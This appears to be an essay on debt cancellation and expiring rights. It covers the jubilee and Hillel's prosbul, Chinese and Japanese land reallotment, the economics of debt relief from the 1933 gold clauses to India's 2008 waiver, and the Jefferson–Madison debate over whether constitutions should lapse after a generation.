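The date of the law also matters. John Bergsma traces the jubilee to tribal society before Israel had kings. Stökl thinks Leviticus 25 took its present form during the exile in Babylon or soon after. If he is right, its writers may have been planning for a country they hoped to rebuild rather than describing one they had lived in.

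A fifty-year cycle also requires people to agree on the count. Most rabbis treated the jubilee as a separate fiftieth year, while Rabbi Judah counted it as the first year of the next cycle. The majority's version meant two fallow years in a row. Leviticus promises a miraculous crop beforehand, but farmers may not have wanted to rely on it. Even for the sabbatical year, which people did keep, modern scholars have proposed calendars that differ by a year.

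### Hillel's way around the release

When the date of a debt remission is known in advance, loans become harder to get as it approaches. Deuteronomy 15:9 warns lenders not to think "The seventh year, the year of remission, is near" and give a poor neighbour nothing. The author evidently expected lenders to reason this way. The only remedy in the text is moral, with blessings promised to those who lend and guilt to those who refuse.

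The biblical ban on interest gave lenders more reason to refuse loans. A lender who can charge interest can raise his rate to cover the loans he expects to lose. Under biblical law, he could get back no more than he had lent. If he expected one borrower in five to wait for the release instead of repaying, he would expect to lose 2 of every 10 shekels he lent.

The rabbis concluded that all debts must lapse in the same year, just as all fields lay fallow in the same year. Drisha's *Shemitat Kesafim and its Challenges* (2021), a collection of the main rabbinic texts in translation, shows that they considered and rejected a reading in which each loan had its own seven years, counted from the day of the loan. That reading would have eased the problem, because lenders would always have had seven years to collect and no time would have been worse than another for borrowing.

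The Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic law from around AD 200, already limits the release considerably. Loans are cancelled, with or without a written contract, but shop credit, unpaid wages and court fines are not, unless the parties have turned them into loans. A loan against a pledge also survives, as does one whose documents the lender has handed over to a court. The rabbis based both of these exceptions on the wording of Deuteronomy, which tells the lender to release what is in his brother's hand. The lender already holds the pledge himself, and a court does not count as a brother.

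The prosbul extended the same idea. According to the Mishnah, Hillel, a sage who lived in the time of Herod the Great, saw that people had stopped lending and introduced the prosbul to get them to start again. The lender declared before named judges that he would collect any debt owed to him whenever he wished, and the judges or witnesses signed. He didn't have to hand over his loan documents first, and a single declaration covered everyone who owed him money.

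A prosbul also required the borrower to own land. *The Curious Case of Prozbul's Disappearance and Resurgence* (Brody, 2022) explains the prosbul as a lien, a legal claim on the borrower's real estate that the court recorded publicly. *The Hellenistic προσβολή and the Prosbul* (Ginsburg, 1962) describes it as a temporary transfer of the lender's rights to the court. The land requirement fits the lien explanation better. It was easy to meet, because the lender could give a landless borrower a scrap of his own land, however small. The rabbis debated whether a beehive would also satisfy the requirement.

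Debts still lapsed every seventh year by default, but a lender could now prevent this with a signed declaration, so mostly careless or badly advised lenders risked losing their loans. Borrowers could get loans in the sixth year but gave up most of their chance of having them cancelled. Whether that was a good exchange depends on how scarce credit had really become, and our only evidence for that is the Mishnah's account.

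Later rabbis were uneasy that a sage seemed to have overruled the Torah. The Babylonian Talmud records two defences. Abaye argued that the sabbatical year in his time rested only on rabbinic authority, so a rabbi could modify it. Rava argued that a court can transfer property from one person to another, and so could let a lender collect. Another rabbi, Shmuel, said he would abolish the prosbul if he had the power.

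The rabbis also hoped that borrowers would repay anyway. A lender whose claim had lapsed was supposed to say "I cancel the debt", but if the borrower insisted on paying, the lender could take the money. The Talmud tells of a rabbi named Rabba who said this to his debtor Abba bar Marta, who took him literally and went home with the money. Another rabbi, Abaye, found Rabba looking miserable, went after the debtor, and taught him what he should have said. The debtor came back and insisted on paying, and Rabba took the money.

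Ginsburg doubts that the prosbul proves people were still cancelling debts in Hillel's day. He points out that Josephus says debts were cancelled in the jubilee and omits the seventh year, and that the Mishnah mentions a ten-year loan without addressing the release that would fall within it. He also argues that Palestine's commerce could not have grown if debts had lapsed every seven years. That last argument is weak, since merchants could lend against pledges or sell on credit and keep their claims. Josephus may also have confused the two laws, which is a common mistake.

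Ginsburg concedes that a debtor could still have invoked the old law, and that lenders would have wanted protection against it. That is enough to explain the prosbul even if few people ever claimed the release. Jacob writes in *Medical frontiers in Jewish law* that Jews used the prosbul for part of the Talmudic period, and then the sabbatical year itself fell into disuse.

### Land that did go back

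Governments in China and Japan ran systems of scheduled land return for centuries, and some of their registers survive. Farmers held most of their land for part of their lives, and officials then reassigned it to someone else rather than restoring it to its ancestral owners.

The Northern Wei dynasty, which ruled northern China, introduced the equal-field system in AD 485. Each man received 40 *mu* of open land and each woman 20. The land reverted to the state when the holder died or grew too old to pay tax. Families could pass on a further plot for mulberry trees, which fed silkworms. The trees took years to grow, so few people would have planted them on land they were going to lose. Despite its name, the system was not fully equal, because owners also received land for their slaves and oxen.

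The Tang dynasty took over the system and issued its own version in 624. An adult man was entitled to 100 *mu* of land, about five hectares. He could leave 20 *mu* to his heirs, and the other 80 were on loan from the state. He was to return half of the loaned land at sixty, and officials took back the rest when he died. They were supposed to reassign the returned land every winter.

Documents preserved in the deserts of the north-west show that officials at Turfan took back small plots and gave them to other people. Registers from Dunhuang list many households with far less land than they were entitled to, so the 100 *mu* there seems to have been more a maximum than a guarantee.

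Officials had a strong reason to make the system work, because each registered man owed the government grain, cloth and labour, which he could hardly supply without land. The jubilee gave nobody in power a comparable benefit, which may partly explain why it left no registers.

The equal-field system lasted for almost three centuries, with interruptions. The population grew faster than the supply of land, while officials and monasteries built up estates that they never gave back. The rules also let families sell land in certain cases, such as to pay for a funeral, and buyers took advantage of this. A man owed the same tax however little land he had received, so many families fled and dropped off the registers. The rebellion of the general An Lushan, from 755 to 763, wrecked what remained of the registration system. In 780 the government began to tax households on the property they held and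 stopped trying to set how much they should have.

Japan adapted the Chinese system in the late seventh century as *handen*. Under the Taihō code of 701, officials drew up a census every six years and used it to allot rice fields. Every free male aged six or over received two *tan*, about a quarter of a hectare, and every free female two thirds as much. When a holder died, the field returned to the pool at the next allotment. Children could not inherit it, though each had a claim to an allotment of their own.

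The system ran short of land within a few decades. To encourage people to clear more, the government in 723 let those who opened new fields with new irrigation works keep them for three generations. Farmers apparently neglected these fields as the deadline approached, and in 743 the government made ownership of newly cleared land permanent. Temples and noble families had the labour to clear land on a large scale, and their estates grew outside the system.

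In 801 the government lengthened the interval between land allotments to twelve years, and many provinces failed to meet even that schedule. The last known order for an allotment dates from 902. A surviving register from Awa province from the same year lists several times as many women as men. The most likely explanation is that families were registering men as women, who received land but owed much less tax.

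## What does cancelling debts do to lending and investment?

A lender who fears a cancellation can charge more interest, make shorter loans or stop lending. The extra interest he needs depends on how likely he thinks the cancellation is.

Suppose he lends silver for one year at an interest rate r, and there is a chance h that the king cancels the debt before it falls due. He gets back 1 + r for each shekel if the king does nothing, and nothing if the king acts. If he could earn a return of ρ on some safe use of his silver, he breaks even when

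(1 + r)(1 − h) = 1 + ρ

A lender who charges 20% interest and faces a one in ten chance of cancellation gets back 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 shekels on average for each shekel he lends, a return of 8%. To average 20%, he would have to charge 33%.

Even that is probably too little. The formula assumes that borrowers always repay unless the king intervenes, and that the lender cares only about his average return. If he has a hundred loans and ordinary misfortune ruins one borrower in ten, he loses about ten loans every year and can plan for it. With a one in ten chance of a royal decree, he loses nothing in most years and then all hundred loans at once, which could ruin him. At 33%, careful borrowers may also stay away while desperate ones still come, in which case he does better to keep his rate down and turn some people away.

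### Surprise, schedule and case by case

If everyone knows the date of a cancellation, no interest rate can protect a lender whose loan falls due after it, because h is 1 and the left side of the formula is zero however high r is. Loans that fall due earlier are safe, so lenders offer shorter loans as the date approaches and then stop lending. Under a release every seventh year, a farmer early in the cycle could borrow over five years to plant an orchard, but by the sixth year he could borrow only until the next harvest. Lenders under rabbinic law avoided this problem by using the prosbul.

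When cancellations come as a surprise, there is no particular time when borrowing is harder, but all borrowers always pay slightly more interest to cover the risk, including those whose loans the king never cancels. If lenders are convinced that a cancellation was the last, they put h, the chance of another, at zero and stop charging this premium.

Personal bankruptcy gives relief to one debtor at a time. Lenders can't tell which borrowers will go bankrupt, but they can estimate how many will and spread the cost over the rest. A judge can also check that the debtor cannot pay, which a general decree doesn't do. But a court has to hear every case, and debtors who don't know the law or fear the court get no relief.

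### When creditors gain from forgiving

Creditors sometimes gain from cancelling part of a debt, because the debtor then has a reason to invest. Suppose a workshop is worth 60 shekels and its owner owes 100. She could spend 10 shekels of her own on a loom that would raise the workshop's value to 90. She won't, because her creditors would take the whole 90. If they cut the debt to 75, she buys the loom, pays them 75 and keeps 15. She is 5 shekels better off, and they get 75 instead of 60.

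Economists call this problem debt overhang. A single creditor could make the bargain with her directly. If there are fifty, each would like the others to forgive while he insists on full payment, so the bargain may never happen. A government that cuts all the debts at once prevents any creditor from holding out.

The United States did something similar in 1933. Most long-term American bonds had a gold clause, which let the creditor demand gold or its current value in dollars. President Franklin Roosevelt was devaluing the dollar, and the official price of gold eventually rose from $20.67 an ounce to $35. Under the gold clauses, debtors would then have owed $1.69 for every dollar of debt. Congress voided the clauses, creditors sued, and on 18 February 1935 the Supreme Court upheld Congress by five votes to four.

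Chicago Booth's *Is It Better to Forgive than Receive?* summarizes economist Randall Kroszner's study of how share and bond prices moved on the news. Shares in firms with debt returned 5% that day, compared with 3.5% for firms without debt. Corporate bonds rose by 0.89% on average, even though their owners had just lost any claim to the extra 69 cents. Bonds of the weakest firms rose most. Government bonds with gold clauses fell because nobody doubted that the government could have paid, so its creditors simply lost money.

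Chicago Booth puts the debt with gold clauses at about $100 billion when GDP was roughly $60 billion, so enforcing the clauses would have added more than a year's output to what debtors owed. An interview published by History News Network puts the debt at about 120% of GDP, which would make the increase about 83% of a year's output.

The rise in corporate bond prices is good evidence that forgiveness can help creditors, but it doesn't measure the whole effect. Congress had voided the gold clauses more than a year and a half before the ruling, so bond prices presumably already reflected most of the loss, and the ruling removed only the remaining chance of payment in gold. It also removed a threat to the whole economy, which is probably why firms without debt gained too. The differences between strong and weak firms are more convincing evidence, since debt overhang would predict them.

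The delay before the ruling also held back investment. Gomes (2024), in *Leverage Risk and Investment*, shows that investment began to recover early at public firms without gold-clause debt. Firms exposed to the clauses kept investment low through 1933 and 1934 because they feared the cancellation would not stand, and raised it sharply once the Court had ruled. Debt relief that a court may undo can therefore discourage investment by the debtors it is meant to help.

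### Relief as insurance

Suppose the harvest fails one year in four, and a farmer who can't repay his loan after a failed harvest loses his farm. He and his lender might both prefer a contract under which he owes nothing if the harvest fails. A lender who needs an average return of 8% would charge 44% interest on such a loan. If the farmer borrowed 100 measures of barley, he would repay 144 in a good year and nothing in a bad one. His average repayment would be three-quarters of 144, or 108, the same as on a plain loan at 8%, but he would keep his farm when the harvest failed.

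People seldom write loan contracts that suspend repayment after a failed harvest, perhaps because they would disagree over what counts as one. A government can provide this protection by suspending debts after bad harvests, and borrowers then pay for it through a higher interest rate, which serves as an insurance premium.

In *Political Intervention in Debt Contracts*, Bolton and Rosenthal (2002) model an economy in which poor farmers borrow from rich ones and bad luck can hit one farm or the whole economy. Everyone can then vote on a moratorium, a temporary suspension of debt payments. When bad shocks are very likely, moratoria that depend on the state of the economy always improve efficiency after a shock has struck. They may also improve efficiency as judged before any loans are made, when lenders can still raise their rates or refuse to lend. Even the threat of a moratorium makes the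 economy more efficient.

The gain before lending is uncertain because it depends on relief coming in bad years but not in good ones. If most voters are in debt, they might vote for relief every year. The gain also depends on lenders surviving the bad years, since otherwise there will be nobody to borrow from afterwards.

By this standard, accession edicts and fixed jubilees are both poor insurance, because their timing doesn't depend on the harvest. An edict issued in response to a famine is much closer to what Bolton and Rosenthal have in mind.

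### What happened to lending afterwards

American farmers had borrowed heavily to expand during the First World War, and when prices fell afterwards, many could not repay. At the worst point of the Great Depression, lenders were foreclosing on nearly 39 of every 1,000 farms a year, according to *Changing the Rules* (Wheelock, 2008). Iowa passed a moratorium on foreclosures in February 1933, and Wheelock counts 27 states that had done so within 18 months.

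These laws delayed payment but did not cancel the debt. Most left the decision to judges, who usually required the farmer to pay rent or interest in the meantime. The Supreme Court upheld Minnesota's law in 1934, partly because the relief was temporary and creditors still received something. It struck down a harsher law in Arkansas that let debtors keep their property for years without paying anything.

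*The Economic Consequences of Foreclosure Suspensions in the Great Depression* (Drall and Rawcliffe, 2026) describes two cases in which judges weighed the debtor's circumstances, whereas a Babylonian edict would have treated both debtors alike. In Iowa, L. E. Julius had lost his farm at a sheriff's sale, but he still owned livestock and machinery and had a promise of $7,500 in refinancing. The court gave him more time to buy the farm back. In Minnesota, a widow named Mary Bukowski had paid nothing for five years and owed over $1,300 in taxes. The state's highest court refused her another year.

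Even this limited relief seems to have made credit scarcer. The economist Lee Alston compared states with and without moratoria and found that private lenders made significantly fewer loans where the laws applied. Wheelock reports that these lenders also tended to charge more, but Rucker's *The Effects of State Farm Relief Legislation on Private Lenders* (1987) notes that the increase Alston found was not statistically significant. In later work that Wheelock describes, Rucker found that local banks and individuals cut their lending more than insurance companies did. That makes sense, because an insurer with mortgages across the country could absorb losses in Iowa, but a bank with most of its loans in one Iowa county could not.

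Drall and Rawcliffe use much finer data. States didn't adopt moratoria at random, so simply comparing states could mislead. They therefore compare counties where many farms had mortgages with counties where few did, before and after the moratoria, in states that adopted them and states that didn't. As a check, they repeat the comparison with 476 neighbouring counties along state borders.

Drall and Rawcliffe estimate that the laws raised local borrowing costs by about 10% in relative terms. On a mortgage at 5%, that would be half a percentage point. By the break-even formula, this increase would compensate a lender for about a 1-in-200 chance each year of losing the whole loan. They attribute only part of the rise to weaker legal protection. The surviving farms were also smaller and had less capital, so lending to them was riskier in any case.

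In 2008, a year before national elections, India's government forgave some or all of the debts of up to 60 million rural households, at a cost of US$16–17 billion, according to the World Economic Forum's *The economic effects of India's farm loan bailout* (2015). That is about $275 per household. The government reimbursed the banks, and a World Bank summary of research on the waiver reports that household debt fell and banks increased their overall lending.

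But repayment got worse. Giné and Kanz (2018), in *The Economic Effects of a Borrower Bailout*, compared districts by how much of their debt the waiver had covered. Loans afterwards went bad faster in districts where it had covered more, and riskier lending by banks did not explain the difference. Defaults also began to follow the electoral calendar more closely, which suggests borrowers were withholding payments in the hope of another waiver. However, borrowers who had been in real distress repaid better after the waiver, while those who could have paid all along repaid worse.

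The break-even formula assumes that a borrower pays until the government cancels his debt, so it leaves out losses from borrowers who stop paying because they expect a waiver. An Indian farmer who expected one the following spring had a reason to stop paying in the autumn, and the bank could then lose money even if the waiver never came.

### What borrowers did with the relief

The Indian waiver did little for the economy. Giné and Kanz found no gain in productivity, wages or consumption to offset the rise in defaults. Kanz (2016), in *What Does Debt Relief Do for Development?*, found that households had healthier finances after the waiver but didn't save, consume or invest more. If debt overhang had been holding them back, they should have invested more once the debt was gone.

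American bankruptcy gives a very different result. Chapter 13 of the bankruptcy code lets people keep most of their property if they repay part of what they owe. Courts assign judges at random, and some judges dismiss cases more readily than others. This is close to an experiment, because lenient and strict judges should receive similar groups of debtors, and later differences between the groups should come from the judges' decisions.

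Dobbie and Song (2015) applied this method to 500,000 bankruptcy filings in *Debt Relief and Debtor Outcomes*. Bankruptcy protection raised annual earnings by $5,562. It also lowered the five-year mortality rate by 1.2 percentage points and the five-year foreclosure rate by 19.1 points. Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Yang (2015) used the same method with credit records in *Consumer Bankruptcy and Financial Health*. They found that protection made people 13.2 percentage points more likely to own a home and reduced their debts in collection by $1,315.

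Most of the effect that Dobbie and Song measured came from people whose cases judges dismissed. They did much worse afterwards, while people who got protection did not improve much, so relief seems mainly to have stopped a decline. One likely reason for the decline is wage garnishment, in which a creditor takes part of the debtor's pay straight from the employer. A debtor who faces this may quit a regular job or work off the books.

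The gap between the two countries probably reflects who got help. Americans who file under Chapter 13 are already in trouble and have applied to a court, whereas the Indian waiver also covered borrowers who could have paid. The American result comes from comparing debtors who all borrowed under the same bankruptcy law, so it can't show how much the law raises interest rates for everyone else.

The Depression moratoria clearly did what their supporters wanted. Drall and Rawcliffe estimate that they saved at least 250,000 farms. The quarter of counties with the most mortgaged farms had about 15% more farms as a result, or roughly 300 per county, and the difference lasted until at least 1960. Federal loans helped make the gain permanent, because many farmers refinanced before the moratoria ran out. In Minnesota, fewer than 5% of eligible debtors ever asked a court for relief. Most bargained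 privately with their lenders, and the law presumably gave them more bargaining power.

Saving small farms had drawbacks. The protected farms used less machinery and other capital and earned less per acre. Farmers' children were more likely to stay in agriculture and miss better-paid factory work after the Second World War. But Drall and Rawcliffe point out that nobody in 1933 could have foreseen the manufacturing boom, and they do not claim to show that people were worse off overall.

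### Land that may be taken back

A farmer who may lose his field has less reason to improve it, especially if the benefits take years to arrive. Suppose a load of manure adds 10 kilograms to each of the next four harvests. If the farmer is sure of the first harvest but has a 10% chance of losing the plot before each later one, he can expect about 34 of the 40 kilograms, so he'll probably still spread the manure. He is less likely to plant a tree that first bears fruit in ten years, because he has only a 35% chance of still holding the land by then. China's equal-field rules dealt with this by letting families keep the land they planted with mulberry trees.

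Village leaders in modern China used to reassign plots from time to time as families grew or shrank, which allowed economists to test whether farmers invest less in land they might lose. In *Hazards of Expropriation* (2002), Hanan Jacoby, Guo Li and Scott Rozelle estimated the risk of losing each plot and compared it with the farmer's use of organic fertilizer, which benefits the soil for years. Farmers used significantly less on plots they were more likely to lose. But the economists calculated that guaranteeing tenure in the area they studied would have brought only minimal gains in efficiency. The result is weak evidence about trees, terraces or wells, which take longer to yield a return.

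### The act and the expectation

Cancelling debts moves wealth from lenders to borrowers, which does not in itself make society richer or poorer. It does damage if it leaves lenders unable to lend or keeps land with people who farm it badly, and it does good if it removes a debt overhang or stops people from abandoning their jobs and farms. These effects would occur even if everyone were certain that debts would never be cancelled again.

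Most of the damage to later borrowers depends on people expecting more cancellations, which leads lenders to charge extra or lend less and borrowers to delay payment. The gold-clause ruling probably did little to create that expectation, since a clause that Congress has voided can't be voided again. Kroszner also thinks it helped that the government acted once and applied one rule to all gold clauses, under an independent court. He contrasts this with Argentina, which in 2002 converted dollar debts into pesos at different rates for different debtors, and in his view probably caused unnecessary chaos. India's waiver came just before an election, which gave borrowers and lenders reason to expect more waivers before later elections.

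The same calculation applies to ancient loans. If the interest rate on barley loans would otherwise have been 20%, as it was for silver loans, a one in ten chance of an edict would have raised it to about 33%, close to what Babylonian farmers paid. But this may be a coincidence, because barley lenders also risked crop failure, and the rate may have been copied from a sharecropper's rent. Where custom fixed the rate, lenders could not raise it as edicts became more frequent, and would have had to refuse loans or disguise them.

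We can't use the modern estimates to work out how large these effects were in Babylon or Judah. American banks wanted their money back, whereas a Babylonian official who lent barley may have wanted the farmer's land or labour more than the interest. None of the modern studies follows a society through general cancellations every decade or so for a century and a half.

If most Minnesota debtors used the law as a bargaining threat and never went to court, Babylonian debtors may have done the same, and lawsuits would then record only a small part of what the edicts did. The two cases differ more in what counts as success. Drall and Rawcliffe consider it a drawback that the moratoria kept families on small farms when factories could have employed them. A Babylonian king benefited from keeping families on small farms, because he had no factories and those families paid him dues and served in his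 army.

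## Should a constitution expire with the generation that made it?

Debt edicts and jubilees cancelled claims built up under the law but left the law itself in place. Thomas Jefferson argued that the law should lapse too. In September 1789 he was the American minister in Paris, where a national assembly was drafting a constitution for France. He wrote to James Madison, a member of the new United States Congress, that every public debt, law and constitution naturally expires after 19 years. Madison replied the following February with most of the objections that people still raise.

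### Jefferson's argument

*Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789) bases its argument on a principle Jefferson calls self-evident, "that the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* defines *usufruct*, a term from Roman law, as the right to use a thing and take its profits without damaging the thing itself. For example, a tenant with the usufruct of an orchard may sell the apples but not cut down the trees.

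When a man dies, his right to his field ends. His children or creditors may get it next, but only because his society has a rule that gives it to them. He therefore has no natural right to leave the field loaded with debts. If he did, he could spend several generations' harvests in his lifetime, and the field would belong to the dead.

Jefferson then extends the argument from one man to a nation. He argues that a society has only the combined rights of its members, so if no member can bind the people who come after him, all the members together can't either. An heir may still have to pay his father's debts, because both live under a society that can make payment a condition of inheriting. Two successive generations have no such authority over them, and Jefferson compares them to two independent nations, neither of which can make laws for the other. He concludes that because government deals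 only with persons and property, which the living control, laws expire with the generation that made them.

The argument is weakest where it moves from one man to a nation. A nation can do things that none of its members can do alone, such as levy a tax, so perhaps it can also make promises that outlive them.

### Nineteen years, thirty-four or twenty-nine

Jefferson first imagines a nation where everyone in a generation is born on the same day, comes of age at 21 and dies at 55. Each generation then rules for 34 years and hands over the country free of debt.

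Because people of all ages live side by side in a real population, Jefferson treated an act as binding until a majority of the people who were adults at the time had died. He took mortality figures from the French naturalist Buffon and applied them to a society with 23,994 births a year. Such a society would have 348,417 people over 21, and half of them would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years.

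The answer is much lower than 34 because most adults at any moment are well past 21. If everyone died at exactly 55, adults' ages would be spread evenly between 21 and 55. Half of them would be over 38, and that half would be dead within 17 years. In Buffon's table, some adults die young and others live past 55, so it takes a little longer for half of them to die.

Some printed texts of the letter, including the extracts in Jefferson's *The Correspondence of Thomas Jefferson*, have laws expiring after 34 years, while Paul Leicester Ford's edition, *The Works of Thomas Jefferson* (1904), has 19. The 34-year version lacks Buffon's figures and uses Dutch rather than Genoese moneylenders in an example. *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* lists several surviving manuscript copies, so the 34-year text probably comes from an early draft. Jefferson seems to have applied the term of his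 imaginary generation to a real one, then corrected himself after working through Buffon's table.

People now live much longer. Using round numbers from recent American life tables, about 99,000 of every 100,000 babies reach 21, and they have on average 58 more years to live. A steady population with 100,000 births a year would therefore have about 5.7 million adults. About 93,000 people reach 50, with 31 years left on average, so about 2.9 million of those adults would be over 50. In 29 years, the people over 50 will be the survivors of today's adults, so about half of today's adults will still be alive. Jefferson's term is therefore now about 29 years. The term grows as people live longer, and in Japan, where they live roughly six years longer, it would be about 32 years.

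Jefferson's term for a constitution has grown by a little over half, while life expectancy at 21 has grown by more than three quarters, from about 33 more years in Buffon's figures to 58 for modern Americans. Deaths now cluster in old age, so fewer adults long outlive their contemporaries.

The calculation also depends on who counts as a maker of the constitution. Suppose 60% of adults vote for it. By Buffon's table, deaths and new adults coming of age would reduce those supporters to less than half of the adult population after about six years. Jefferson still gives the constitution 19 years because he treats the majority's decision as everyone's, and so counts all adults at the time of the vote as its makers.

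Jefferson's later statement that a new majority takes over after 19 years also assumes a population of constant size. The American population was growing by about 3% a year, so new adults would have outnumbered the survivors after perhaps a dozen years. Most adults could not vote in any case. About 39% of Virginia's population was enslaved in 1790, including people owned by Jefferson and Madison.

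### Why repeal was not enough

Jefferson cared most about public debt. He imagined Louis XV's generation borrowing from Genoa on the promise of paying nothing for 19 years and then interest of 12⅝% a year for ever. That rate follows from 5% compound interest, which turns a loan of £100 into about £252.70 after 19 years. A year's interest on that sum at 5% is about £12.63. Jefferson thought the next generation would owe nothing if Louis XV's had spent the money on food and drink.

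Jefferson wanted France to declare void whatever part of a future public debt was still unpaid after 19 years. Lenders would then insist on being repaid in time. A government that borrows 100 livres at 5% and never repays the principal pays 5 livres a year. If it had to clear the debt in 19 years, it would pay about 8.3 livres a year. Jefferson hoped this would make governments slower to go to war on credit. He also suggested that American patents and copyrights should last 19 years instead of 14, partly to get people used to the number.

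Jefferson argued that the power to repeal laws was no substitute for having them expire. It would work as well only if the majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction. But the people cannot assemble themselves, he wrote, and their representation is unequal. Factions take over public councils, bribery corrupts them, and private interests lead representatives astray. A law that stays in force until it is repealed can therefore outlast its support. Elbridge Gerry made much the same point in Congress about import duties.

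A constitution is harder to change than an ordinary law. Amending the American one requires the approval of three quarters of the states, so 13 of the 50 can block a change. The 13 least populous states together have less than a twentieth of the country's population.

### Madison's reply

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790), Madison raised different objections to expiry for constitutions, for ordinary laws, and for commitments that a legislature can't cancel at will, such as public debts.

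A constitution that lapsed on a fixed date might leave an interregnum, a period in which nobody had authority to govern. Jefferson argued against relying on repeal because the people cannot assemble themselves and factions control the councils. If he was right, the same obstacles may well prevent agreement on a new constitution before the deadline. After that, the rules for electing a convention would have expired too.

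Madison also feared that regular revision would create factions that would not otherwise exist. Conner (2025), in *Jefferson and Madison Letters*, links this fear to his longstanding worry about short-lived majorities overriding everyone else.

A constitution under frequent revision would also lose the respect that comes with age. Madison had made this argument in Federalist 49, one of the newspaper essays of 1787–88 in favour of the proposed Constitution. Jefferson had earlier suggested letting any two of the three branches of government, each by a two-thirds vote, call a convention to change a constitution or correct breaches of it. Madison answered that every such appeal to the people implies some defect in the government, so frequent appeals would weaken its authority. He accepted that a nation of philosophers might not need this reverence for its constitution, but he did not expect such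 a nation to exist.

Federalist 49 also raises a more practical objection. Members of the legislature knew more people than judges or officials did, so they would win many of the seats at a convention and then judge their own conduct. Public passion, rather than reason, would decide the outcome. Madison still wanted a way to appeal to the people on "great and extraordinary occasions", and Federalist 50 considers appeals at fixed dates.

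Respect for an old constitution helps losing candidates accept an election and governments obey a court. But people can also come to revere a bad constitution because it is old, which makes its faults harder to correct. Conner observes that the American Constitution has lasted, as Madison hoped. Its survival doesn't settle his dispute with Jefferson, because Jefferson also expected rules that are hard to repeal to last, whether or not people still wanted them.

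### Debts, property and silence

On debts, Madison agreed that nature gives the earth to the living, but only in its natural state. The dead cleared the fields and built the roads, and people who enjoy these improvements owe something for them. A war against an invader also benefits people not yet born. Madison thought the American debt of his day, most of it from the War of Independence, might be an example.

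Suppose a town borrows money to build a sea wall that will last sixty years. Jefferson's rule would require the town to repay the loan within 19 years, and later residents would have the wall free for another 41. Madison's test is that descendants should not inherit debts greater than the benefits they receive. It would allow a longer loan for the sea wall, but neither man's rule would allow a loan for Louis XV's imaginary banquet. Madison conceded that few national debts would pass his test.

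Ordinary laws raised a different problem, because most property rights depend on them. If those laws lapsed, people who wanted the old rules back would fight people who wanted new ones. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached, steady work would seem less worthwhile, and shrewd speculators would profit at others' expense. Buyers under the jubilee could work out what a field was worth because they knew when it would be returned and to whom, whereas buyers under Jefferson's rule would have to guess what the next legislature would do.

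Madison also argued that the obstacles Jefferson complained about, which protect bad laws from repeal, would hinder the renewal of good ones. If a country had 1,000 laws and renewed 99% of them on time, ten would still lapse, and the law of inheritance might be among them.

Madison saw no solution except tacit assent, the idea that people accept a law if they don't object to it. He thought Jefferson needed this idea too. Majority rule is itself a convention, so in strict theory everyone must agree to it before a majority can bind anyone. Unless silence counts as agreement, each new adult would have to accept majority rule explicitly. In Buffon's society, that would mean 10,675 people a year, or about 29 a day. A vote every 19 years would not solve the problem, since it would bind people who had never agreed to let a majority decide.

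This is Madison's best argument against Jefferson's premises, but tacit assent has a serious weakness, which David Hume had already described in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). A poor labourer who speaks no foreign language and lives on his daily wages can't easily leave his country, so staying there doesn't show that he consents to its government. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who doesn't consent to the captain's authority by staying when his only alternative is to jump into the sea.

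Madison did not reject the principle altogether. He thought it could restrain people from placing unjust burdens on their successors, and said he would be glad to see the United States adopt it for that purpose, though he had little hope that it would.

### Generations overlap

Hume thought people should obey governments because society cannot survive without them, not because they have consented. If one human generation left all at once and another replaced it, as happens with silkworms and butterflies, the newcomers could choose a government without regard to the old one. But people die and are born every hour, so for the sake of stability the newcomers must generally accept the constitution they find.

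Jefferson imagined a society much like Hume's butterflies, in which one generation replaces another all at once. Real generations overlap, and his use of the mortality table partly solves this problem by setting a term that doesn't depend on a single day of replacement. But it doesn't give everyone an equal say. Someone who turns 21 just before a vote can take part at once, while someone who turns 21 just after it must wait until 40, or until 50 if the term is based on the modern figure.

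A fixed term gives nearly everyone who lives to an ordinary old age at least one vote on the constitution, while most people under a permanent, hard-to-amend constitution never get one. This is a better reason for regular votes than the claim that generations are separate nations, and it doesn't require the term to be exactly 19 years.

### Paine, Condorcet and the French constitution of 1793

Thomas Paine raised the question in 1786, as Cutterham points out in *Jefferson, Paine, and the Question of Generations*, though Jefferson later believed that nobody had raised it before. Pennsylvania's legislature had repealed the charter of the Bank of North America. Paine argued that it had no power to do so, because the charter was a contract and the state remained the same body however often voters replaced its assembly. A few pages later, he proposed that all laws lapse after thirty years, arguing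 that nobody has a right to govern the people who come after him.

Cutterham sees this as a move from opposing Jefferson's position to anticipating it. But the two halves are compatible, because a state could honour its contracts through many changes of assembly and still release the next generation from them.

Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, calls Jefferson's starting point commonplace, because writers on natural law had treated the earth as a common stock since at least the seventeenth century.

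By 1791, Paine no longer relied on automatic expiry. In *Rights of Man* he denied that the English Parliament of 1688 could bind later generations for ever, but he accepted that an old law stays in force until the living repeal it, because their failure to do so "passes for consent". This argument resembles Madison's idea of tacit assent, and it is open to Jefferson's objection that laws are hard to repeal.

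In 1789 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet also used mortality to set a limit of about twenty years. His draft constitution for the French Republic, which he presented in February 1793, required a national convention to revise and improve the text in the twentieth year, rather than letting it expire. Citizens could also ask for a convention sooner.

Condorcet's opponents gained control and adopted a different constitution that June. Its declaration of rights stated that one generation cannot subject future generations to its laws, but the constitution set no date for its own revision. A revision could begin only if a tenth of the local voters' assemblies in more than half of the departments asked for one. All the assemblies would then vote on whether to hold a convention. Voters approved the constitution by a huge majority that summer, but in October the government postponed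 it until peace came, and it never took effect.

Jefferson came to favor scheduled revision over expiry. In 1789 he argued that a constitution should lose its force after 19 years. He was still writing in 1813, in *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to John Wayles Eppes*, that the earth belongs to the living. In 1816 he told Samuel Kercheval that a constitution should provide for its own revision every nineteen or twenty years, so that people would have a chance to repair it. Conner describes him as faithful to his principle all his life, which seems right, although he changed how he would apply it.

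### The modern dispute

The philosopher Michael Otsuka defends the sovereignty of each generation in *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003). He starts from John Locke's view that people are naturally free and that only their own consent can put them under a government. If that is right, the consent of people who died two centuries ago can't bind anyone now. But the same reasoning raises Madison's question about majority rule, because if I need to consent for myself, a vote by my own generation that goes against me seems to bind me no more than a vote by my ancestors.

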